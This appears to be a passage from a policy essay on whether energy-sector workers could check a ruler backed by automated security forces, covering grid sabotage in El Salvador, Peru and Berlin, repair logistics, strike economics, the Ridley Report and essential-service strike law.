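Insurgents in El Salvador and Peru kept up sabotage for years. In El Salvador, guerrillas of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) attacked the power system during much of the 1980–1992 civil war, and US aid helped pay for repairs. The guerrillas never overthrew the government, but the 1992 peace agreement reduced the army and let the FMLN become a legal party. It won the presidency in 2009.

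The outages may have encouraged the government to negotiate by making the war more expensive. But the guerrillas also had thousands of fighters, who attacked the capital in 1989, and the end of the Cold War changed both sides' foreign support. We can't say the outages did much to bring about negotiations without evidence that separates their effect from that of these other pressures.

In Peru, the Maoist insurgents of Shining Path repeatedly blacked out Lima in the 1980s and early 1990s, but they did not take power either. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution, citing the insurgency as one reason, and many Peruvians supported him. Police captured Shining Path's leader that September, and the insurgency declined. Shining Path also massacred civilians, so the blackouts were only one reason people turned against it.

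The Salvadoran and Peruvian armies, like Myanmar's, could keep patrolling during a blackout, so neither campaign tested a government whose soldiers needed the grid. An automated security force could keep patrolling only if it had another source of power.

### Why sabotage is poor leverage

To gain something from an outage, a group has to tell the government what it wants and offer to restore the power in return. The unions in Haryana could do both, since they named the license they opposed and their members went back to work when the government gave in.

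Saboteurs who hide their identity can hardly negotiate, and even if the government meets their demand, customers have no power until crews finish the repairs. The Crimean activists were in a stronger position because they acted openly and could let the crews through. Jarábik reports that they signaled they might let crews repair one of the four damaged towers.

Sabotage also harms people who have no say in the dispute. Besides the death in Moore County, OSW reports trouble moving patients and housing elderly people during the Berlin blackout. A strike can harm patients too, but strikers can exempt hospital lines, as they did in Jammu and Kashmir, or send a crew when someone is in danger.

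The loss of public support for saboteurs is harder to measure. Russian state pollsters reported that 93.1 percent of Crimeans would reject a new electricity contract if it called Crimea part of Ukraine. They apparently carried out the poll within hours of an order from President Vladimir Putin, during an occupation, so it is poor evidence of what people thought. Still, a government can easily blame saboteurs for cold homes after a blackout, even if its own neglect made the grid fragile.

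Sabotage can also give the government a reason to watch people more closely. After the January attack, Berlin's government wanted to monitor more sites with video cameras and AI, according to Volksstimme's *Drängende Fragen nach dem Blackout in Berlin*. Data protection law often restricts cameras in public places there, but the city thought its police law allowed them. Courts and voters can limit such measures in a democracy, but a ruler who already wanted an automated security force could use an attack to justify building it faster.

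### Repair decides how long an outage lasts

In Berlin, crews first restored power to about 14,000 customers by connecting medium-voltage cables in the affected districts to parts of the network that still worked. Emergency generators supplied care homes and some of their neighbors. The last 19,900 households, 44 percent of the total, had to wait until the fifth day for a temporary high-voltage line.

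The permanent repair takes far longer. *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026), a status page from the grid operator Stromnetz Berlin, gives a target of the end of 2026, nearly a year after the attack. Customers hardly notice this work because temporary lines supply them, but workers still have to build and maintain those lines.

A rough formula shows how the number of workers matters:

time without power = time before work can start + hours of work needed ÷ number of people on the job at any time

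Suppose a temporary repair takes 20,000 hours of work and can start at once. With 200 people working at a time, around the clock, it would take 100 hours. That would require 400 people on 12-hour shifts. With only 50 people working at a time, it would take 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. The delay could be shorter if much of the work can't be split among 200 people, or longer if the missing workers include the only ones who can join high-voltage cables.

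Slow repairs also make it more likely that one outage will overlap with the next. If storms, accidents or sabotage cause serious damage at random about once a month, at least one district would be without power 13 percent of the time with the full repair crew, and 43 percent of the time with only a quarter of the crew.

Workers also need the right parts. Large transformers are among the slowest to replace, because few factories make them and they build each one to order for a particular size and voltage. In 2024 and 2025, US buyers often waited two years or more for one. Customers would rarely be without power for that long, since utilities can usually reroute supply or install a substitute.

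Aysta lists several ways Duke Energy shortens the wait. It keeps spare transformers, but a spare helps only if it matches the damaged unit. Otherwise, the company can bring in a mobile transformer on a trailer or use one of the production slots it reserves with manufacturers. It also stores parts such as bushings, the insulated connections between a transformer and its lines, so crews can sometimes repair a unit instead of replacing it.

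A ruler could buy spare transformers years in advance, and a state that owned the whole grid could use fewer designs so that each spare would fit more sites, but the spares would be useless if workers refused to move or install them. A large transformer can weigh over 100 tonnes. Moving one takes specialist haulers, and substation crews then have to assemble, connect and test it.

### Guards, spares and other routes

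Guards can protect a few important sites, but covering a whole grid takes a very large number of them. At five people per post, keeping one guard around the clock at each of China's roughly 100,000 substations would take half a million people, not counting those needed for power lines. A government that had replaced most of its soldiers and police with machines would not have that many people to spare.

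Cameras, drones and robots could do much of the watching instead, and an automated security force should be fairly good at this. Better surveillance could deter some attackers and help police catch others, so sabotage might become harder just as the force became more dependent on electricity. But cameras produce false alarms that somebody has to check.

Alternative routes for power are probably the most useful protection, because they help no matter what caused the damage. Customers served by the Metcalf substation kept their power through a month of repairs, while those in Berlin waited days for a new connection. Berlin plans to add cable connections in the affected district until 2030. A second route takes many lineworkers years to build, so a government has to build it while those workers are still willing to work.

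The size of the affected area also limits what saboteurs can achieve. The January blackout hit less than 3 percent of Berlin's population. An automated security force spread evenly across the city would have kept grid power for about 97 percent of its equipment, and could have sent charged robots into the blacked-out area from elsewhere.

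## Does a smaller energy workforce have more power or less?

In a smaller energy workforce, each worker can do more harm by refusing to work, but a government can pay, watch and select the whole group more cheaply. The number of workers probably matters less than whether the power system can run without them for longer than it takes to replace them.

### Why fewer workers might have more power

Automation usually removes the easiest tasks first, so the people who remain do the work that software and robots can't yet do. A plant with 40 technicians may have ten who can repair its turbine controls. If the plant cuts its staff to eight, perhaps only one of them can, and a government might struggle to replace that technician even if it had thousands of ordinary electricians.

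A small occupation also has fewer retired workers, instructors and apprentices to call on. The specialists at one site may be the only people in the country who know its equipment.

Small groups can organize more easily too. Twenty operators who have worked together for years can agree over dinner to stop work. A strike by 50,000 people usually takes a union, meetings and a public call to stop work, so the government will almost certainly hear about it beforehand.

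Punishing strikers does more harm to a government that has few specialists. If it dismisses 100 strikers as a warning, it loses 0.2 percent of a workforce of 50,000 but 5 percent of a workforce of 2,000.

### Why they might have less

An extra $200,000 a year would nearly triple the pay of a typical US dispatcher. Paying that to 50,000 workers would cost $10 billion a year, while paying it to 2,000 would cost $400 million. A rich state could afford either, but a poor one might be able to afford only the $400 million.

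This assumes that workers would accept a raise that is generous by ordinary standards. They could instead demand a share of what the government stands to lose:

most the government would pay each worker = loss it would avoid ÷ number of workers

A government that would lose $1 billion in a walkout could offer the workers up to that amount to prevent it, which is $20,000 each for 50,000 workers or $500,000 each for 2,000. A small workforce is therefore cheap to buy off only if its members underestimate their value or can't agree to refuse together.

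Money may not win the loyalty of someone who wants the ruler gone, and a worker with large savings can afford to quit. A ruler could hold back part of the pay until retirement, so that workers would lose it if the regime fell.

A ruler who wants loyal dispatchers would do better to choose them before automation shrinks the occupation, while there are still plenty of people to choose from. If one in ten of the 8,600 US dispatchers supported him, he would have 860 candidates for a control room that needs 20. If only 200 dispatchers were left, the same share would give him 20 candidates and nobody in reserve.

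### Coal miners and oil workers

In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) argues that coal gave workers power over governments and that oil took some of it away. By the late nineteenth century, he writes, industrial countries moved huge amounts of energy from a few coalfields along a few railways, canals and docks. Large numbers of workers worked at the junctions of these routes, where they could slow or stop the supply.

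Miners also worked in pairs underground with little supervision, and they often went on strike to defend that independence. Between 1881 and 1905, US coal miners struck about three times as often as workers in major industries did on average. Mitchell thinks the threat of joint strikes by miners, railway workers and dockers helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programs and universal suffrage.

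Oil needed fewer workers for the same amount of energy, because underground pressure pushed it to the surface. The workers stayed above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines replaced railways. If a strike closed one oilfield, companies could send tankers to another. In the 1940s, a Lebanese official complained that a single cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the city's oil terminal and refinery together.

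This fits the view that a smaller workforce has less power. But Columbia News, his university's news service, attributes the miners' political power to both their numbers and their access to mines, rail yards and processing plants. An energy workforce could shrink and still keep its access.

Mitchell's examples show oil workers using that kind of access. During an uprising in Iraq in 1948, strikers shut down K3, a pumping station where a pipeline split into two branches. K3 supplied gasoline that other stations needed, so the union posted guards to stop gasoline from leaving the site. The strike lasted two weeks, until the company surrounded the site with machine guns and armored cars and cut off the food supply. The strikers then marched toward Baghdad, and police caught them in Fallujah. In Iran, strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring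 down the shah.

Historians have also found that miners in similar positions didn't always behave alike, and recent histories that Mitchell cites stress how much mining communities differed. *A War of Position?* (Vinen, 2019), a study of Britain's preparations for the 1984–85 miners' strike, describes a ballot in January 1982 in which miners in Scotland and Wales voted to strike while almost three quarters of those in the Midlands voted against it. They all worked for the same state-owned coal company but had different economic interests.

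The link between coal mining and democracy is also weaker than Mitchell's account might suggest. Norway and Denmark gave most adults the vote by 1915 without a large coal-mining workforce. They imported coal, so dockers and railway workers may have had some of the same leverage, but other causes must have mattered too.

Electricity workers partly resemble both groups. Like oil workers, they are few for the amount of energy they handle, and a transmission grid can usually reroute power. But many feeders have only one route, and a few dozen dispatchers can control the supply of a whole region.

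### Rulers who need fewer people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp gave the best-known account of why refusal can bring down a ruler. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers have no power of their own and depend on the obedience of soldiers, officials and workers. If enough of them stop obeying, the ruler can't enforce his orders or even punish those who disobey.

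Sharp listed the number of people who cooperate with a ruler and their skills and knowledge as separate sources of the ruler's power. Automation reduces a ruler's need for large numbers of people much sooner than his need for certain skills. On Sharp's account, a few thousand energy workers could therefore still threaten a ruler who no longer needed millions of other people. But this applies only to people whose cooperation the ruler still uses, because people replaced by machines have none to withdraw.

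*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to the whole state. Governments have long needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, and automated forces kept order, governments would have less reason to give people what they want. Unions would also lose leverage because employers could replace workers with AI.

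Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. They can use this money to keep officials and the military loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their rulers share some of the oil money even though they don't depend much on taxes from their citizens, perhaps because they fear unrest or want support.

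*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Energy workers could interrupt it, since data centers need electricity. But they would have to act before the government could do without them, and with gradual automation there may never be an obvious time to act.

### How many people have to refuse?

A walkout stops a site only if too few people remain to run it. New York's grid control room needs a staff of about 35, or 20 if software cut the positions on each shift from seven to four. The number who can leave before the control room has to close depends on how many hours the others work:

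| Hours a week for those who stay | Share of staff needed | Refusals that would stop a staff of 35 | Refusals that would stop a staff of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 40% | 22 | 13 |
| 56 | 60% | 15 | 9 |
| 42 | 80% | 8 | 5 |

Few people can work 84 hours a week for more than a week or two. A walkout by ten of the 35 operators would therefore fail at first but could succeed later, once the others had to return to normal hours. With a smaller staff, the same share of workers has to refuse, but fewer people have to trust one another.

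A government could cheaply protect a small control room by hiring more operators than it needs. If it employed 40 people for the four positions instead of 20, 33 would have to refuse to work to close the control room in the first week. At $300,000 each, the extra 20 people would cost $6 million a year. Doubling a workforce of 50,000 at the same pay would cost $15 billion a year.

Coordination can matter more than the size of the staff. If each operator decides alone and has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that enough refuse to stop the control room in the first week is 9 percent with a staff of 35 and 13 percent with a staff of 20. If they all follow a joint decision that has a 50 percent chance of being a refusal, the chance of stopping the control room is 50 percent with either staff, and hiring extra people who join the agreement doesn't lower it.

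A ruler would therefore want to keep operators from trusting one another. He could rotate them between teams, plant informers among them, or hire people from groups that dislike each other. These measures would also damage the teamwork that operators need in an emergency.

### Britain prepares for a miners' strike

The *Ridley Report* (1977), by the Nationalised Industries Policy Group, a Conservative group led by the member of Parliament Nicholas Ridley, considered how a future government could resist strikes in state-owned industries. It estimated that Britain could survive a coal strike for six weeks and a dock strike for eight, and put the figure for an electricity strike at zero.

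It therefore recommended treating coal and electricity workers differently. To prepare for a coal strike, the government should build up coal stocks at power stations, plan for imports, recruit non-union truck drivers, and let power stations burn oil as well as coal. It should also cut off state money to strikers and have a large mobile police squad to deal with violent picketing. The group saw very few defenses against electricity workers, so it advised special care not to provoke them. It thought the only realistic short-run response to unions in vital industries was to "pay up."

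The report later became famous as the supposed plan for the 1984–85 miners' strike, which the miners lost. Some of its ideas resembled what the government did, but Vinen finds little evidence that ministers referred to it once in power. The party's headquarters had trouble finding a copy.

Margaret Thatcher's government was also much less confident than people commonly believe. In February 1981, plans to close mines threatened to cause a national strike. Coal stocks would not have lasted long, and the government backed down within a week. It then built up coal stocks at power stations, at first mainly to deter a strike. By 1984, planners thought they could withstand a strike for little more than six months.

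The strike lasted a year, and the miners' disunity helped the government survive it. A substantial minority kept working, which nobody in government had expected. A simple formula shows why this mattered so much:

weeks the coal lasts = coal in stock ÷ (coal burned each week − coal delivered each week)

A stock of 30 million tonnes of coal lasts 20 weeks if power stations burn 1.5 million tonnes a week, and 50 weeks if working miners also supply 0.9 million tonnes a week. These round numbers are illustrative. Police kept mines open and coal moving, and Vinen notes that much of the coal the power stations burned was still underground when the strike began.

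The government also treated electricians generously before the strike, because it needed them to keep the power stations running and could stockpile coal but not electricity. A ruler with an automated security force could use fuel stocks to outlast a strike by miners or fuel drivers, but he would still need people to run the plants that burned the fuel.

### Strike bans and essential-service laws

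The Ridley group rejected new bans on strikes in vital industries because it expected them to provoke a political fight and achieve very little. Many governments have such bans, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, accepts some of them. According to the ILO's *Digest of decisions and principles of the Freedom of Association Committee*, a government may ban all strikes only in an acute national emergency and for a limited time. It may also restrict or prohibit strikes in essential services, meaning those whose interruption would endanger people's lives, safety or health.

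The ILO committee counts electricity as an essential service, so energy workers' right to strike has weaker protection than that of most other workers. Those who give up the right should have access to impartial conciliation and arbitration in return. Some countries instead only require strikers to keep a minimum service running. Italy limits strikes in essential services under a 1990 law. A union has challenged that law as too strict before the European Committee of Social Rights (2026).

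In May 2026, the International Court of Justice said by ten votes to four that a 1948 ILO treaty protects the right to strike. But the opinion isn't binding and doesn't define how far the right extends, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026). Governments often ignore the right. The International Trade Union Confederation counted violations in 87 percent of countries in its index (ITUC, 2025), though it represents unions and uses its own definition of a violation.

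A ban doesn't necessarily prevent a strike. US federal employees cannot legally strike, but about 13,000 air traffic controllers did in August 1981. President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, non-striking controllers and military controllers kept a reduced number of flights going, but the government needed years to rebuild the workforce. Meanwhile, it could limit air traffic. A grid operator could also cut demand, but only by leaving customers without power.

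A strike ban is easier to enforce in court against a smaller workforce. Courts would struggle to try 40,000 strikers, the number who walked out in Haryana, but could probably deal with 2,000. Jailing specialists doesn't keep the plant running, though, because they can't operate it from jail. Fines and threats against pensions are more useful to a government that wants people back at work.

### Can a ruler force people to work well?

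Governments can force skilled workers back to work quickly. In December 2010, a walkout by air traffic controllers closed most of Spain's airspace. The government declared a state of alarm, put the controllers under military command and threatened them with prison. Within about a day, most were back at work and flights had resumed. The controllers were few, well paid and easy to identify, which fits the view that a small group is easier to control. But their dispute was over working conditions, and they might have held out longer against a government they wanted to overthrow.

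Most of the licensed reactor operators at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left despite severe threats. A ruler could stop operators from leaving by keeping them and their families on a guarded site, but this would work less well for lineworkers, who have to travel to do their jobs.

Keeping people at work doesn't guarantee effort. Operators can slow the work by following every rule to the letter, ordering unnecessary inspections and waiting for written approval before each step. A guard can force them to open a valve but not to volunteer that a pump sounds wrong. Engineers loyal to the ruler could spot some of this, but a ruler with enough of them to check every decision could have them run the plant instead.

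The ruler could instead punish the whole crew whenever the power failed. Suppose a plant has 10 ordinary failures a year and a disloyal operator causes one more. If the ruler can't tell them apart, 10 of his 11 punishments will fall on people who did nothing wrong. Operators would have good reason to hide faults or refuse to restart a damaged machine, and outages could get worse.

The ruler could also give the crew good reasons to cooperate. Energy workers depend on the grid too, and many would keep it running for hospitals and their own families even under a government they hated.

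A small energy workforce may also use its leverage only for itself. Coal miners were so numerous that their demands overlapped with those of millions of other workers. A few thousand specialists could get high pay, good housing and protection from arrest in return for keeping the power on for a security force that everyone else feared.
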